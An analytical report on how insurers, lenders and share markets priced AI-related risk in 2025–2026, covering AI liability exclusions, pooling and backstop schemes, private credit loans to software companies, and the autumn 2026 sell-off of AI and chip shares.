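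AI cover is often narrow. Some policies apply only to models the buyer has listed, and only when the buyer uses them for the listed purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most large language models. Insurers also exclude failures at the company that supplies the model, because such a failure could hit all their customers at once. A business may therefore be able to insure against its own misuse of a model but not against a defect in the model. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from state-regulated insurers that restores the cover contractors lose under the exclusions.

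The limits are also low for large companies. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million, more than twice Munich Re's limit, alleging that Google's AI search summaries made false claims about it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but that much cover doesn't exist.

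Anthropic makes the same point in its prospectus, warning that in a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate ...", according to CBS News. Anthropic has legal reasons to include every possible warning, but people who sell AI insurance agree with it, even though they would gain from saying the opposite.

A $50 million policy makes little financial difference to a company that had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It can still be useful as a sign that an outsider has tested the model and is prepared to lose money if the test was wrong.

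### The underwriting company's study

AIUC published its study in July 2026, with more than 30 authors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The study argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Most of the study draws on existing surveys, public incident records and the history of insurance.

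Its best-known claim is that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, a figure Trout and colleagues take from an outside source. Hindustan Times attributes a similar figure to the broker Aon, three of whose employees co-wrote the study. The exact number is doubtful, because the study also quotes a warning that insurers don't know how exposed they are. It is still very plausible that most of the exposure is silent, since few policies mention AI.

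The other prominent figure is about $100 billion, the direct damage from a catastrophe scenario. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, stresses that the scenario is not a forecast. The study argues that such an event could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. Insurers could not set a premium from this without knowing how likely the event is.

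Insurers have paid losses of this size before. Verisk (2026) estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes now average $171 billion a year worldwide. But insurers collect premiums for hurricanes every year and spread the losses over many events. They have collected almost no premiums specifically for AI, and a single event could cause the whole $100 billion. Verisk also reports that American property and liability insurers made an underwriting gain of $31.7 billion in the first half of 2026, a good half-year.

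AIUC compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the worst incidents escalated from invented refund policies to lawsuits over deaths. If both trends are real, past claims will make AI look safer than it is, because the rare expensive cases have barely begun to reach insurers. But the data are noisy and cover only a few years.

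Another estimate, that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of output over ten years, is much weaker. AIUC took the International Monetary Fund's forecast of the gains from AI and varied an index of how well the country is prepared for AI from 0.71 to 0.79. The lower value reduces the gains by $154 billion and the higher one increases them by $51 billion. The calculation doesn't test whether better insurance would move the index that far, so the estimate mostly reflects the values AIUC chose.

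PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call the study's warnings exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. AIUC does sell what the study recommends, and many of the other authors work for insurers or brokers who could earn money from it. The objection matters most for the $100 billion and $200 billion figures, which depend on assumptions the authors chose. It is a weaker objection to the study's warning about silent cover, because law firms that represent policyholders also report that ordinary policies may cover AI losses, and those firms gain if companies can rely on the policies they already have instead of buying new ones.

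### Does refusing cover price the risk?

When insurers refuse to sell cover, there is no price to observe. At most, the refusal shows that the lowest premium they would accept is higher than customers would pay. In the shared-model example, that premium was $83,000, although the expected claim was only $10,000. If insurers refused to sell such policies because claims were correlated, an observer might wrongly conclude that they thought claims were very likely. Insurers may also refuse because they can't estimate the risk or don't know how courts will decide.

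An exclusion can still act as a hidden price rise. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for general liability insurance, and AI accounts for $500 of the expected claims. If the insurer adds CG 40 47 at renewal and keeps the premium at $10,000, the company pays the same for less cover. If the insurer instead offers a choice between $10,000 with the exclusion and $10,800 without it, the $800 difference is a price for AI risk. Economists could use such offers to study how insurers price AI risk, but no public data on them exist.

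Exclusions shift the risk from insurers to the company's owners, its lenders and the people it harms. Trout and colleagues note that financiers already refuse to lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance. A bank that lends to a software company would have a similar reason to check whether the borrower's liability policy still covers AI. If a court awards damages that bankrupt the borrower, a lender without collateral may have to share what is left with the victims.

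Verisk defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a customer at all. The argument is good as far as the customer's ordinary risks are concerned, such as a visitor slipping on a wet floor. But the AI risks would still be excluded, and someone other than the insurer would have to pay for any losses.

### Nuclear accidents, industry pools and compulsory cover

If an American nuclear plant has an accident, private insurers provide about $500 million for victims. If that is not enough, the operators of all the country's reactors together contribute up to about $16 billion. Victims depend on the government for anything beyond that.

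Because nuclear operators share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects their plants and a mutual insurer that gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since become much rarer. Despite having little data, insurers by the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

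AI developers could afford a similar pool. Five companies could match the reactors' $16 billion by contributing $3.2 billion each, and could cover a $100 billion catastrophe by contributing $20 billion each. But a disaster would probably cut revenue and share prices across the industry just when the companies had to pay. Developers are direct competitors, so they may be reluctant to let rivals inspect unreleased models. A pool also could not easily collect from the makers of open models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's knowledge.

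The law requires nuclear operators, like most drivers, to buy liability insurance. Compulsory cover for AI would help victims and make careless companies pay more. Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance can also improve safety. Injuries in American industry fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had required employers to insure their workers, though better machinery also contributed. But if a law required $1 billion of AI cover when insurers sell only $50 million, it would effectively ban anyone who could not get a policy.

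It also would not fully correct the incentives created by limited liability. In the earlier example, releasing a model with a 10% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage raised the expected value of the developer's shares by $300 billion. If premiums equaled expected claims, the developer would have to buy more than $3 trillion of cover before the release lost it money. No insurer or pool could provide that much, so preventing such a release would require direct regulation.

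### Terrorism and government backstops

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, and many stopped covering terrorism. Major construction projects stalled, and airlines needed emergency help from governments to keep flying. In 2002 Congress created a backstop, under which the government pays part of the largest losses, and required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack large enough to trigger the scheme, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest until the industry's losses reach $100 billion.

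Suppose a similar scheme covered AI, and an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums faced $2 billion in AI claims. The insurer would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1.8 billion, or $560 million in all, and the government would pay the other $1.44 billion. Because the insurer would know its largest likely loss, it could offer cover that it now refuses.

Some industry officials have called for an American government backstop for AI insurance. The terrorism scheme is a good precedent for restoring cover after a shock, but a poor one for preventing harm. The owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists, so cheap insurance doesn't make an attack much more likely, but an AI developer decides how carefully to test its own models. The terrorism scheme charges insurers nothing in advance, and an AI scheme on the same terms would subsidise the riskiest developers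 most. The government could avoid this by charging a fee that rises when a developer does badly in safety tests, though the tests would have to keep up with new models.

### Cyber insurance without a backstop

Insurance against hacking developed without a US government backstop. At first, ordinary policies often covered hacking without mentioning it, and insurers and customers fought over the wording for years. Insurers later added exclusions, sold separate cyber policies and required basic security measures such as two-factor authentication. They introduced many of these requirements only after a wave of ransomware attacks pushed premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021.

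Cyber insurance covers only part of the risk businesses face. It pays for 28% of an insured company's losses from an average breach, according to figures cited by Trout and colleagues. Insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers, and Lloyd's of London told its insurers in 2022 to exclude many state-backed attacks. If governments do nothing, AI insurance will probably develop in the same way, with useful policies for ordinary mistakes and very little cover for catastrophes.

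Insurers have also begun excluding AI risks before separate coverage for them is widely available. When ISO removed cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. They have far fewer options for AI. Shared incident records would help insurers develop AI policies. Companies should find it easier to share an AI's error rates than the details of a hack, which can help other attackers.

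### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass extreme risks to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put, say, $500 million into a trust and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the insurer takes the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay.

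If an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and the safe interest rate is 4%, a one-year bond that pays nothing after a catastrophe would have to promise about 5.05% for investors to earn 4% on average. Investors would want more than that, because an AI disaster would probably also make AI shares crash, and they would lose money on the bond when they could least afford it. Hurricane bonds are attractive partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. If investors in the AI bond demanded 9%, roughly one of the five percentage points above the safe rate would cover the expected loss, and the other four would be a risk premium.

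Such a bond would give the risk of an AI catastrophe a public price, which would move as investors reassessed it. The event that triggers a payout would be hard to define. A hurricane bond can pay out when measured wind speeds pass a threshold, but no instrument can measure whether AI caused a cyberattack or a power cut. The contract could instead pay when insured losses from all large cyberattacks exceed a certain amount. That would be much easier to verify, but the price would also reflect the risk of attacks that had nothing to do with AI.

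## Software companies and their private lenders

No AI catastrophe has yet caused insurers or investors a large loss, but in early 2026 investors had to decide quickly how much business AI would take from software companies. An index of software shares that includes Oracle, Salesforce and Workday fell by a quarter between 12 January and 23 February. The fall followed the release of AI tools that could do much of what these companies' products do, which makes it the clearest repricing of displacement risk so far. Investment funds had lent software companies more than $500 billion, and those loans have no daily price.

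### The sell-off of early 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, on 12 January. On 30 January it added 11 plug-ins that adapted the agent to jobs such as sales, finance, legal work and customer support (ITPro, *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*). Some investors saw the tool as a replacement for widely used business software, according to Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026). By 10 February, the software and services companies in the S&P 500 had lost about $1 trillion of market value in two weeks (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned*, 2026).

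The fear soon spread to other industries. On 5 February Anthropic released a version of Claude that analyses company data and filings, and financial services shares fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). Insurance brokers' shares dropped after a program connected with OpenAI was released. In logistics and wealth management, announcements by small start-ups caused sharp falls, according to Dagens. A start-up's announcement usually reveals little about what AI can do, so investors in those industries were probably nervous already.

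Some software shares had been falling for months. Between 29 October 2025 and 5 February 2026, Oracle's fell nearly 50% and ServiceNow's more than 40%, according to Analytics Insight's *US Software Stocks Slide as AI Tools Raise Concerns Over Business Models*. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres, so its fall probably reflects disappointment risk as well as displacement risk.

Shares in the companies spending most on AI fell too. Microsoft and Amazon lost more than 16% in the weeks after their January results, because investors doubted that the spending would pay off. AI could upend other businesses and still fail to earn a return. If several companies sell similar AI cheaply, software companies lose customers, AI developers earn too little, and the businesses that use AI keep most of the gains. Julia Wang of Nomura, a Japanese bank, argued instead that investors were contradicting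 themselves by fearing both outcomes.

The wider technology market recovered quickly, and the Nasdaq Composite was back at record highs by May, according to Investing News Network (2026). But the index is a poor guide to software companies, because chip makers had their best quarter on record, and a software index that has fallen 25% must rise 33% to regain its old level. Investors moved money into software in September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development and chip shares fell. We would expect this if fear of displacement by AI was still holding software share prices down, since slower progress would give software companies more time to adapt.

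### Half a trillion dollars of loans

Private credit is lending that investment funds, rather than banks, negotiate directly with borrowers. It totaled about $1.4 trillion in the second half of 2025, a tenth of the debt of nonfinancial American companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Funding Risks*, part of its May 2026 financial stability report. Software had become the largest sector among borrowers because private equity firms had bought many software companies with borrowed money.

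Loans to companies that sell software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19% of private credit funds' direct loans, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The most detailed figures come from business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized companies and must report every loan each quarter. BDCs have lent software companies about $115 billion, a fifth of their lending, according to a BIS bulletin, *AI disruption in private credit* (2026). Octus, a credit data company, put software at about 32% of BDC investments on 31 March. The BIS and Octus probably define software differently, and the gap between their figures makes it hard to estimate how much a given fund could lose.

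Software companies also use leveraged loans, which banks arrange for heavily indebted borrowers and sell to many investors. Investors trade these loans, so their prices react quickly to news. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that lending to software companies was a significant part of the riskier credit markets and that concern about AI had affected the prices of their leveraged loans. But riskier credit as a whole had not repriced materially by late June, and credit spreads were still narrow by historical standards.

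### Why lenders trusted subscriptions

A software company's customers usually renew, because changing systems means moving their data and retraining staff. Lenders could therefore treat the company's next year of revenue as nearly certain and lend it several times its yearly profit.

Take the customer-service software company from the section on climate disclosure. It owes $500 million at 9% and earns $60 million a year before interest. Suppose a private equity firm had paid $900 million for it, or 15 times its profit, using the $500 million loan and $400 million of its own money. The lenders lose nothing unless the company's value falls by more than 44%. The table shows what happens if AI replaces some of the employees who use the software:

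| Paid users lost | Yearly profit before interest | Company's value at 15 times profit | Company's value at 10 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $900 million | $600 million |
| 10% | $49 million | $732 million | $488 million |
| 20% | $38 million | $564 million | $376 million |
| 30% | $26 million | $396 million | $264 million |

If buyers will still pay 15 times profit, the company can lose a fifth of its users and remain worth more than its debt. But if buyers will pay only 10 times profit because they expect it to lose more users, losing a tenth is enough to make the company worth less than its debt.

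The collateral gives lenders little protection. An airline's lender can repossess an aircraft and lease it to another airline, but a software company owns little besides its code, customer contracts and name. If it fails because AI does the same job more cheaply, all three lose value just as the borrower stops paying.

At the end of 2024, before the sell-off, more than 40% of companies with private loans were already spending more cash on their operations than they took in, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) findings that PYMNTS summarises in *IMF Warns of Vulnerabilities in the Private Lending Industry*.

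### How the loss stays hidden

Funds usually value private loans once a quarter. These loans have no market price, so the manager estimates their value from the borrower's accounts and the yields on similar loans. The estimate tends to stay close to the amount lent as long as the borrower pays its interest. In the first quarter of 2026, the reported values of BDCs' software loans fell by less than the prices of comparable traded loans, according to Octus. Private lenders cut the value of their shares in software companies more sharply than that of their loans, which could mean that further cuts to the loans will follow.

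A borrower short of cash can also postpone the problem by paying in kind, which means adding the interest to its debt. A loan of 100 at 10% then grows to 121 in two years. The fund records 21 of income without receiving any money, and the borrower, already short of cash, owes more. Payments in kind averaged 8% of listed BDCs' investment income in 2025 (With Intelligence's *All Eyes On Europe As Cracks Emerge In Private Credit*). The Bank of England says that lenders have also extended loans for struggling borrowers, and that this may not be sustainable.

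When a fund is slow to mark down its assets, investors have a reason to withdraw before it does. Suppose a fund reports that each of its 100 shares is worth 1.00 when the true value is 0.80. An investor who withdraws at the reported price gains 0.20 per share at the expense of those who stay. If investors withdraw five shares at that price, each remaining share is worth 0.79. If they withdraw 40, each remaining share is worth 0.67.

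Most private credit funds avoid this by locking up investors' money for 7 to 10 years. But funds that allow regular withdrawals, which are sold mostly to wealthy individuals, hold about a fifth of the sector's net assets. BDCs of this type typically limit withdrawals to 5% of the fund's value each quarter. The limit protects investors who stay, but the Bank of England points out that it can also lead investors to withdraw sooner. If investors ask for 10% and the fund pays out 5%, everyone gets half of what they requested. An investor who expects this will ask for twice as much, or ask before needing the money.

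### A leveraged fund

Most of these funds also borrow, which magnifies their losses. Consider a fund with 100 of investors' money and 100 of debt:

| | Loans | Debt | Investors' money | Debt divided by investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| The loans lose 10% | 180 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| The fund sells 20 of loans and repays debt | 160 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
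| Investors withdraw 5%, and the fund sells 8 more | 152 | 76 | 76 | 1.00 |

If a fund holds 200 of loans, financed by 100 from investors and 100 of debt, a 10% loss on the loans costs investors 20% of their money, because the fund still owes its lenders 100. To return to its old ratio of debt to equity, the fund must sell 20 of loans and repay debt with the proceeds. If investors then withdraw 4, the fund must sell another 8 of loans, because it also has to repay 4 of debt to maintain that ratio.

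The sales can cause further losses. If buyers pay only 90% of what the loans are worth, the fund has to sell 25 instead of 20 to restore its ratio, and investors lose another 2.5. Other funds that hold loans to the same companies may then have to lower their valuations. The BIS bulletin found that a few large BDCs lend to a shared pool of borrowers.

According to the Federal Reserve, business development companies (BDCs) that allow withdrawals have $306 billion of assets and $161 billion of equity, so their liabilities are about 0.9 times equity. A 10% loss on their assets would therefore cost investors 19% of their money. But if software companies account for a fifth of a fund's loans and the other loans hold their value, the software loans would have to lose half their value for the fund to lose 10% of its assets.

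The fund doesn't always have to sell loans. American law lets most BDCs owe up to twice their equity, a limit this fund would reach only after losing 25% on its loans, though the banks that lend to it may set stricter terms. A fund can also borrow to pay departing investors, but this leaves it more indebted. After the 10% loss, borrowing 4 to pay a withdrawal would raise the ratio of debt to equity from 1.25 to 1.37.

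Covenants can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one. A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to profit. Suppose the software company's covenant requires it to keep its debt below ten times its profit. The company would break the covenant after losing about 9% of its paid users, although it could pay its interest until it had lost about 13%. The lending fund could then demand a higher interest rate, more money from the owners or early repayment. The fund would also have to revalue the loan, which it may have carried at nearly full value the previous quarter, and the revaluation could push the fund over a limit in its own agreement with a bank.

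### Withdrawals and bank lines

In late 2025, investors began asking to withdraw more of their money from private credit funds. In the first quarter of 2026, several funds received requests for much more than 5% of their value, and most managers enforced the 5% limit on withdrawals. Even so, withdrawals exceeded new investment for the first time since these funds began, according to the Federal Reserve. Investors withdrew about $7 billion and put in $5 billion (Mondaq's *The Enterprise Software Debt Crisis*).

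*After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line* (Kelly, 2026) reports that investors withdrew $12.7 billion from private credit funds in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, investors in Blackstone's main private credit fund asked to redeem about 10% of its shares. AI was only one of the reasons, since several high-profile bankruptcies in 2025 had already alarmed investors.

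Managers disagreed about how to respond. Blackstone returned more than the usual 5% to calm its investors. GlobalCapital's *In the software meltdown, it's not the liquidity, stupid* (2026) warned that this could backfire by leaving a fund with the loans that are hardest to sell. By the third quarter, the pressure was easing in parts of the market, and requests at Blue Owl's flagship fund fell again (KSL's *Private credit roundup*). In November, managers told the analyst Steven Chubak that requests could drop below 5% by the first half of 2027. Managers have an interest in sounding confident, but Blue Owl's figures support their view.

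A run on these funds looks unlikely. The Federal Reserve calculated that the ten largest have enough cash and bank credit to meet withdrawals at the 5% limit for at least nine months. Managers can also refuse withdrawals altogether. The Fed expects the main damage to be that riskier companies find it harder to borrow. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) also ranks private credit among the problems that are growing but may be less urgent.

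Much of the safety margin is bank credit, so it depends on the banks. At the end of 2025 American banks had committed $2.6 trillion in credit to other financial companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. About a quarter of this, roughly $650 billion, was for private equity, BDCs and other private credit funds, and that amount had grown by 17% in a year. GlobalCapital calls bank lending to private credit funds limited, and $650 billion is only about 2% of the assets of American banks and credit unions.

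Banks reduced their commitments to some private credit funds in late 2025 and raised them for others, which the Federal Reserve considers normal. In July 2026 the Bank of England found that some banks were examining their exposure to private markets more closely after recent defaults. The Bank of England is also testing how a shock would spread through those markets. The European Central Bank wrote in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* that even banks with little direct exposure to AI could suffer through their links with private credit funds.

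### Defaults in 2026

Private credit defaults almost doubled in the third quarter, from 0.8% to 1.5% of the money lent, according to the investment bank Houlihan Lokey. About 98% of the increase came from broken covenants rather than missed payments. Chris Cessna, a managing director at the bank, said such breaches often end in a waiver or a change to the loan (Noto, 2026, *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*).

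AI does not seem to be the main cause of the defaults. Health care had the highest default rate, at 4.6% of the money lent, followed by consumer companies at 2.5%, so the rate for software must have been below 2.5%. Most of the health care defaults were by groups of medical providers that had borrowed too much to buy other businesses.

Default rates depend heavily on the definition. Houlihan Lokey's rate for the third quarter was 1.5%, or 3.7% if every borrower counts equally, because small companies default more often. The credit rating agency Fitch reported a record 9.2% for 2025 (Vega Economics (2026)). Following one measure over time is therefore safer than comparing different measures.

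### Did shareholders overreact, or were lenders slow?

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the fear about software "extremely overblown", according to S&P Global. He argued that many customers won't risk moving their data to new AI systems until doing so is safer. The BIS bulletin also found no effect on BDCs' software loans by July. According to Octus, a smaller share of software loans paid interest in kind in the first quarter. We would expect a larger share if software companies were running out of cash.

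But shareholders could have been right even if the loans are healthy. If the example company's value falls by a quarter, like the software index, it drops from $900 million to $675 million. Its owners lose more than half of their $400 million, but the $500 million loan is still fully covered. A share's value also depends on profits decades away, whereas most of these loans fall due within a few years. Lenders to coastal school districts are in a similar position, since most of their bonds mature before rising seas would reach the districts.

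Ives's argument is stronger for the next year or two than for the long run. Customers who are slow to change systems delay the loss of revenue, and that delay mainly helps lenders. Shareholders also need new customers to keep choosing the software, and new customers have no old data tying them to it.

The evidence that lenders were slow comes mainly from prices. The BIS bulletin found that BDCs charged software companies no more than other borrowers for their exposure to AI, and that credit spreads had recently narrowed. Investors in BDC shares also didn't distinguish between funds with more and less software. Listed BDCs had lost 16% of their value since the previous summer, according to GlobalCapital. For a fund with as much debt as equity, that means a loss of about 8% on all its loans. If software were the only cause, software loans would have to be worth 40% less, which is hard to believe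 when so few software companies had defaulted. Most of the fall probably came from other worries.

David Carruthers of Credit Benchmark, which collects banks' own estimates of default risk, argues that credit markets noticed the danger nearly two years before shareholders did, because software companies' credit quality began to worsen in 2023 (WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026)). The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT, but interest rates had also risen steeply, which would have hurt indebted software companies anyway. A bank can also lower its rating of a borrower without charging more for the loan.

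Lenders have reacted more clearly in what they are willing to finance. Vukelj (2026) writes in *Private Credit* that direct lending to software companies owned by private equity firms was declining by October, with a few exceptions. Some funds have also become choosier about data centres. Like the insurers that exclude AI, these lenders are avoiding some of the risk instead of charging more for it, so spreads on the loans they still make understate their concern.

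Lenders were slow to change their loan valuations and the interest they charged, but their loans have so far performed much better than software shares. Shareholders may have overreacted, but the loan data cannot prove it. The IMF's concern that valuations lag behind borrowers' finances remains reasonable.

A harder test will come when the loans fall due. Octus calculates that 35% of the money BDCs have lent to software companies matures in 2028 and 2029. Suppose the example company's profit has fallen to $50 million by then, and a new lender will offer only six times profit, or $300 million. The company would be $200 million short of repaying its $500 million loan. Even if it has never missed an interest payment, its owners would have to find the $200 million or leave the old lenders with a loss.

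## The sell-off of autumn 2026 and the debt behind data centres

Lenders to data centres, unlike lenders to software companies, lose money if AI earns too little to cover the rent. In the autumn of 2026 this disappointment risk began to push share prices down sharply. By late November American chip shares were 40% below their peak, and investors were asking who would repay the money companies had borrowed to build data centres.

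### From September to December

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the improvement of their most powerful models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 0.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Two funds that own chip makers' shares lost 4.4% and 5.3%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. The Nasdaq soon recovered and set a record in October.

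Much larger falls followed the American midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Shares rose the next day, but on 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, the S&P 500 4.4% and chip shares about 12%, according to IBTimes UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points*.

A week later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, one of which raised national security concerns. Nvidia's shares opened 13% lower. They had already fallen about 25% from their early October peak, according to Gulf News' *Shock move*.

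The Nasdaq lost 2.2% on 19 November and another 5.3% on 20 November, which erased its gains for the year. Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November. The company's shares rose 31% that day and added $952 billion of market value, the largest one-day gain for any stock in American history, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Jokes ‘I Don’t Have A Computer’*. But on 25 November the American government proposed new tariffs, and the Nasdaq was briefly 20% below its record, according to *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent* (2026). The index recovered some of its losses before AI shares dropped again on 4 December.

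The size of the loss depends on the starting date. The figures for 27 November come from the Indian broker JM Financial, as reported by NDTV Profit (2026). The closing prices for 4 December come from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

| Index | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Start of 2026 | 4 December | +6.6% |
| S&P 500 | 14 September | 4 December | −4.2% |
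| S&P 500 | 2026 peak | About 27 November | −8.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Start of 2026 | 4 December | +4.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 14 September | 4 December | −7.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | October record | 5 November | About −12% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Record close | Low point on 25 November | −20% |
| American chip index | 2026 peak | About 27 November | −40.1% |
| South Korea's Kospi | 2026 peak | About 27 November | −48.5% |

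Investors who had held a broad American share fund since the start of 2026 were still in profit in early December, but those who had bought chip shares at the peak needed a 67% gain to break even.

### What set off the falls

Several kinds of news hurt AI shares, and some of it came well before the autumn:

| Kind of risk | News | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Amodei calls for slower development, 12 September 2026 | Chip funds lose 4–5% on the next trading day |
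| Regulation | Democrats win Congress and local voters restrict data centres, 3 November 2026 | The Nasdaq rises on 4 November and loses 5.5% on 5 November |
| Financing | Reports that Nvidia may guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI, July 2026 | Nvidia falls about 4.5% during the day |
| Interest rates | The ten-year Treasury yield reaches 5%, September 2026 | No separate fall |
| Competition | DeepSeek releases a cheap, capable model, January 2025 | Nvidia loses 17% in a day |

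Interest rates explain less of the sell-off than one might expect. Higher rates reduce the value of distant profits most, so they should hurt AI shares more than others. But most of the rise in long-term rates came before the big falls. The 30-year Treasury yielded 5.38% on 14 September and 5.42% on 3 December. Rates could still have contributed, because the same high rate hurts companies more as their borrowing grows each quarter.

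Regulation probably mattered more. Voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by JM Financial's count. Texas, which has 27% of planned American data-centre capacity, elected a governor who had promised to halt approvals until the state passed new protections, according to Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds*. But investors already knew most of the results on Wednesday, when shares rose, and did not sell until Thursday. They may have been reacting to news that leading Democrats wanted quick action, including a national moratorium.

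Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI computing power, fell for a second day, even though a ban on new data centres should make existing ones more valuable. Investors were apparently also worried about how such companies would pay their debts. The fund manager Mark Fuchs said that AI shares had been falling for more than a month because of high valuations, weak cash flow and the cost of borrowing, and that the election had made existing worries worse.

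The July reaction is the clearest sign of concern about financing, because the reports were about little else. Fortune (2026) attributes the fall in Nvidia's shares to fear of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its customers' purchases of its own products. In the available figures, the fall lasted less than one trading day, so it is a small piece of evidence.

The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a sharper but shorter fall. Its model nearly matched OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost, and investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value and the Nasdaq fell 3.1%, but the index regained about two-thirds of its loss the next day. In the autumn of 2026, one piece of bad news followed another, and the Nasdaq fell more than 5% on two separate days.

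Investors treated Huang's resignation mainly as a problem for Nvidia. Shares in its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose as Nvidia's fell, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). But his return also lifted other AI companies. Shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips, jumped 27%, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia stock surges 33% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026). One possible reason is that Huang had used Nvidia's cash to support its customers, and investors feared that a successor would be less willing to.

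### Fear of harm or fear of lower spending

September is the best test of whether AI catastrophe moves share prices, because the news was about safety. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", and Altman called the risk of human extinction "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Different fears should have produced different patterns on the following Monday:

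| What investors feared | Chip makers | Large buyers of chips | Other shares | Long-term government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Fall | Fall about as much | Fall, somewhat less if profits come sooner | Fall |
| A huge cyberattack that people survive | Fall | Fall | Most fall, security companies rise | Probably rise |
| Less spending on data centres | Fall steeply | Rise or hold steady | Change little | Change little |
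| Actual moves on 14 September | Fell 4–5% | Mostly rose | Mixed; security companies rose | Fell |

The pattern fits lower spending best. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by late morning Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had gained between 1.4% and 2%, although Amazon had lost 1.6%. The part of the S&P 500 that includes Alphabet and Meta closed up 2.8%.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI progress slows, the large cloud companies can stop building and earn money from the data centres they already have. Nvidia would lose orders, while its customers would have more cash. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that Meta and others could use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both explanations concern who profits from AI, and neither requires investors to believe that AI is dangerous.

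Long-term bonds fell that day, as they would if investors feared extinction, but the fall may have had other causes. Yields had been rising since the week before, oil cost more than $105 a barrel, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days. The rise in cybersecurity companies' shares is a better sign that some investors took the warnings seriously. More cyberattacks would increase demand for the companies' products, so these shares can rise on fear of ordinary attacks as well as catastrophic ones.

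Any new fear of extinction must have been small. Suppose that for the average share, the return investors require exceeds the growth of payouts by four percentage points. If fear of extinction had caused the entire fall in the S&P 500, investors would have raised their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by only about 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. For a chip maker with a gap of two points, because more of its profits lie far in the future, the same change would have lowered the share price by about 1%, but the chip funds lost roughly five times that.

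Investors may still think a catastrophe is possible. They already knew Amodei's views, so they may have learned little about the danger from his essay. The essay also contained good news about safety, because a disaster would become less likely if the leading developers slowed down. That could have cancelled the effect of the warning. Luria doubted that any slowdown was real, since no company had announced a halt to training.

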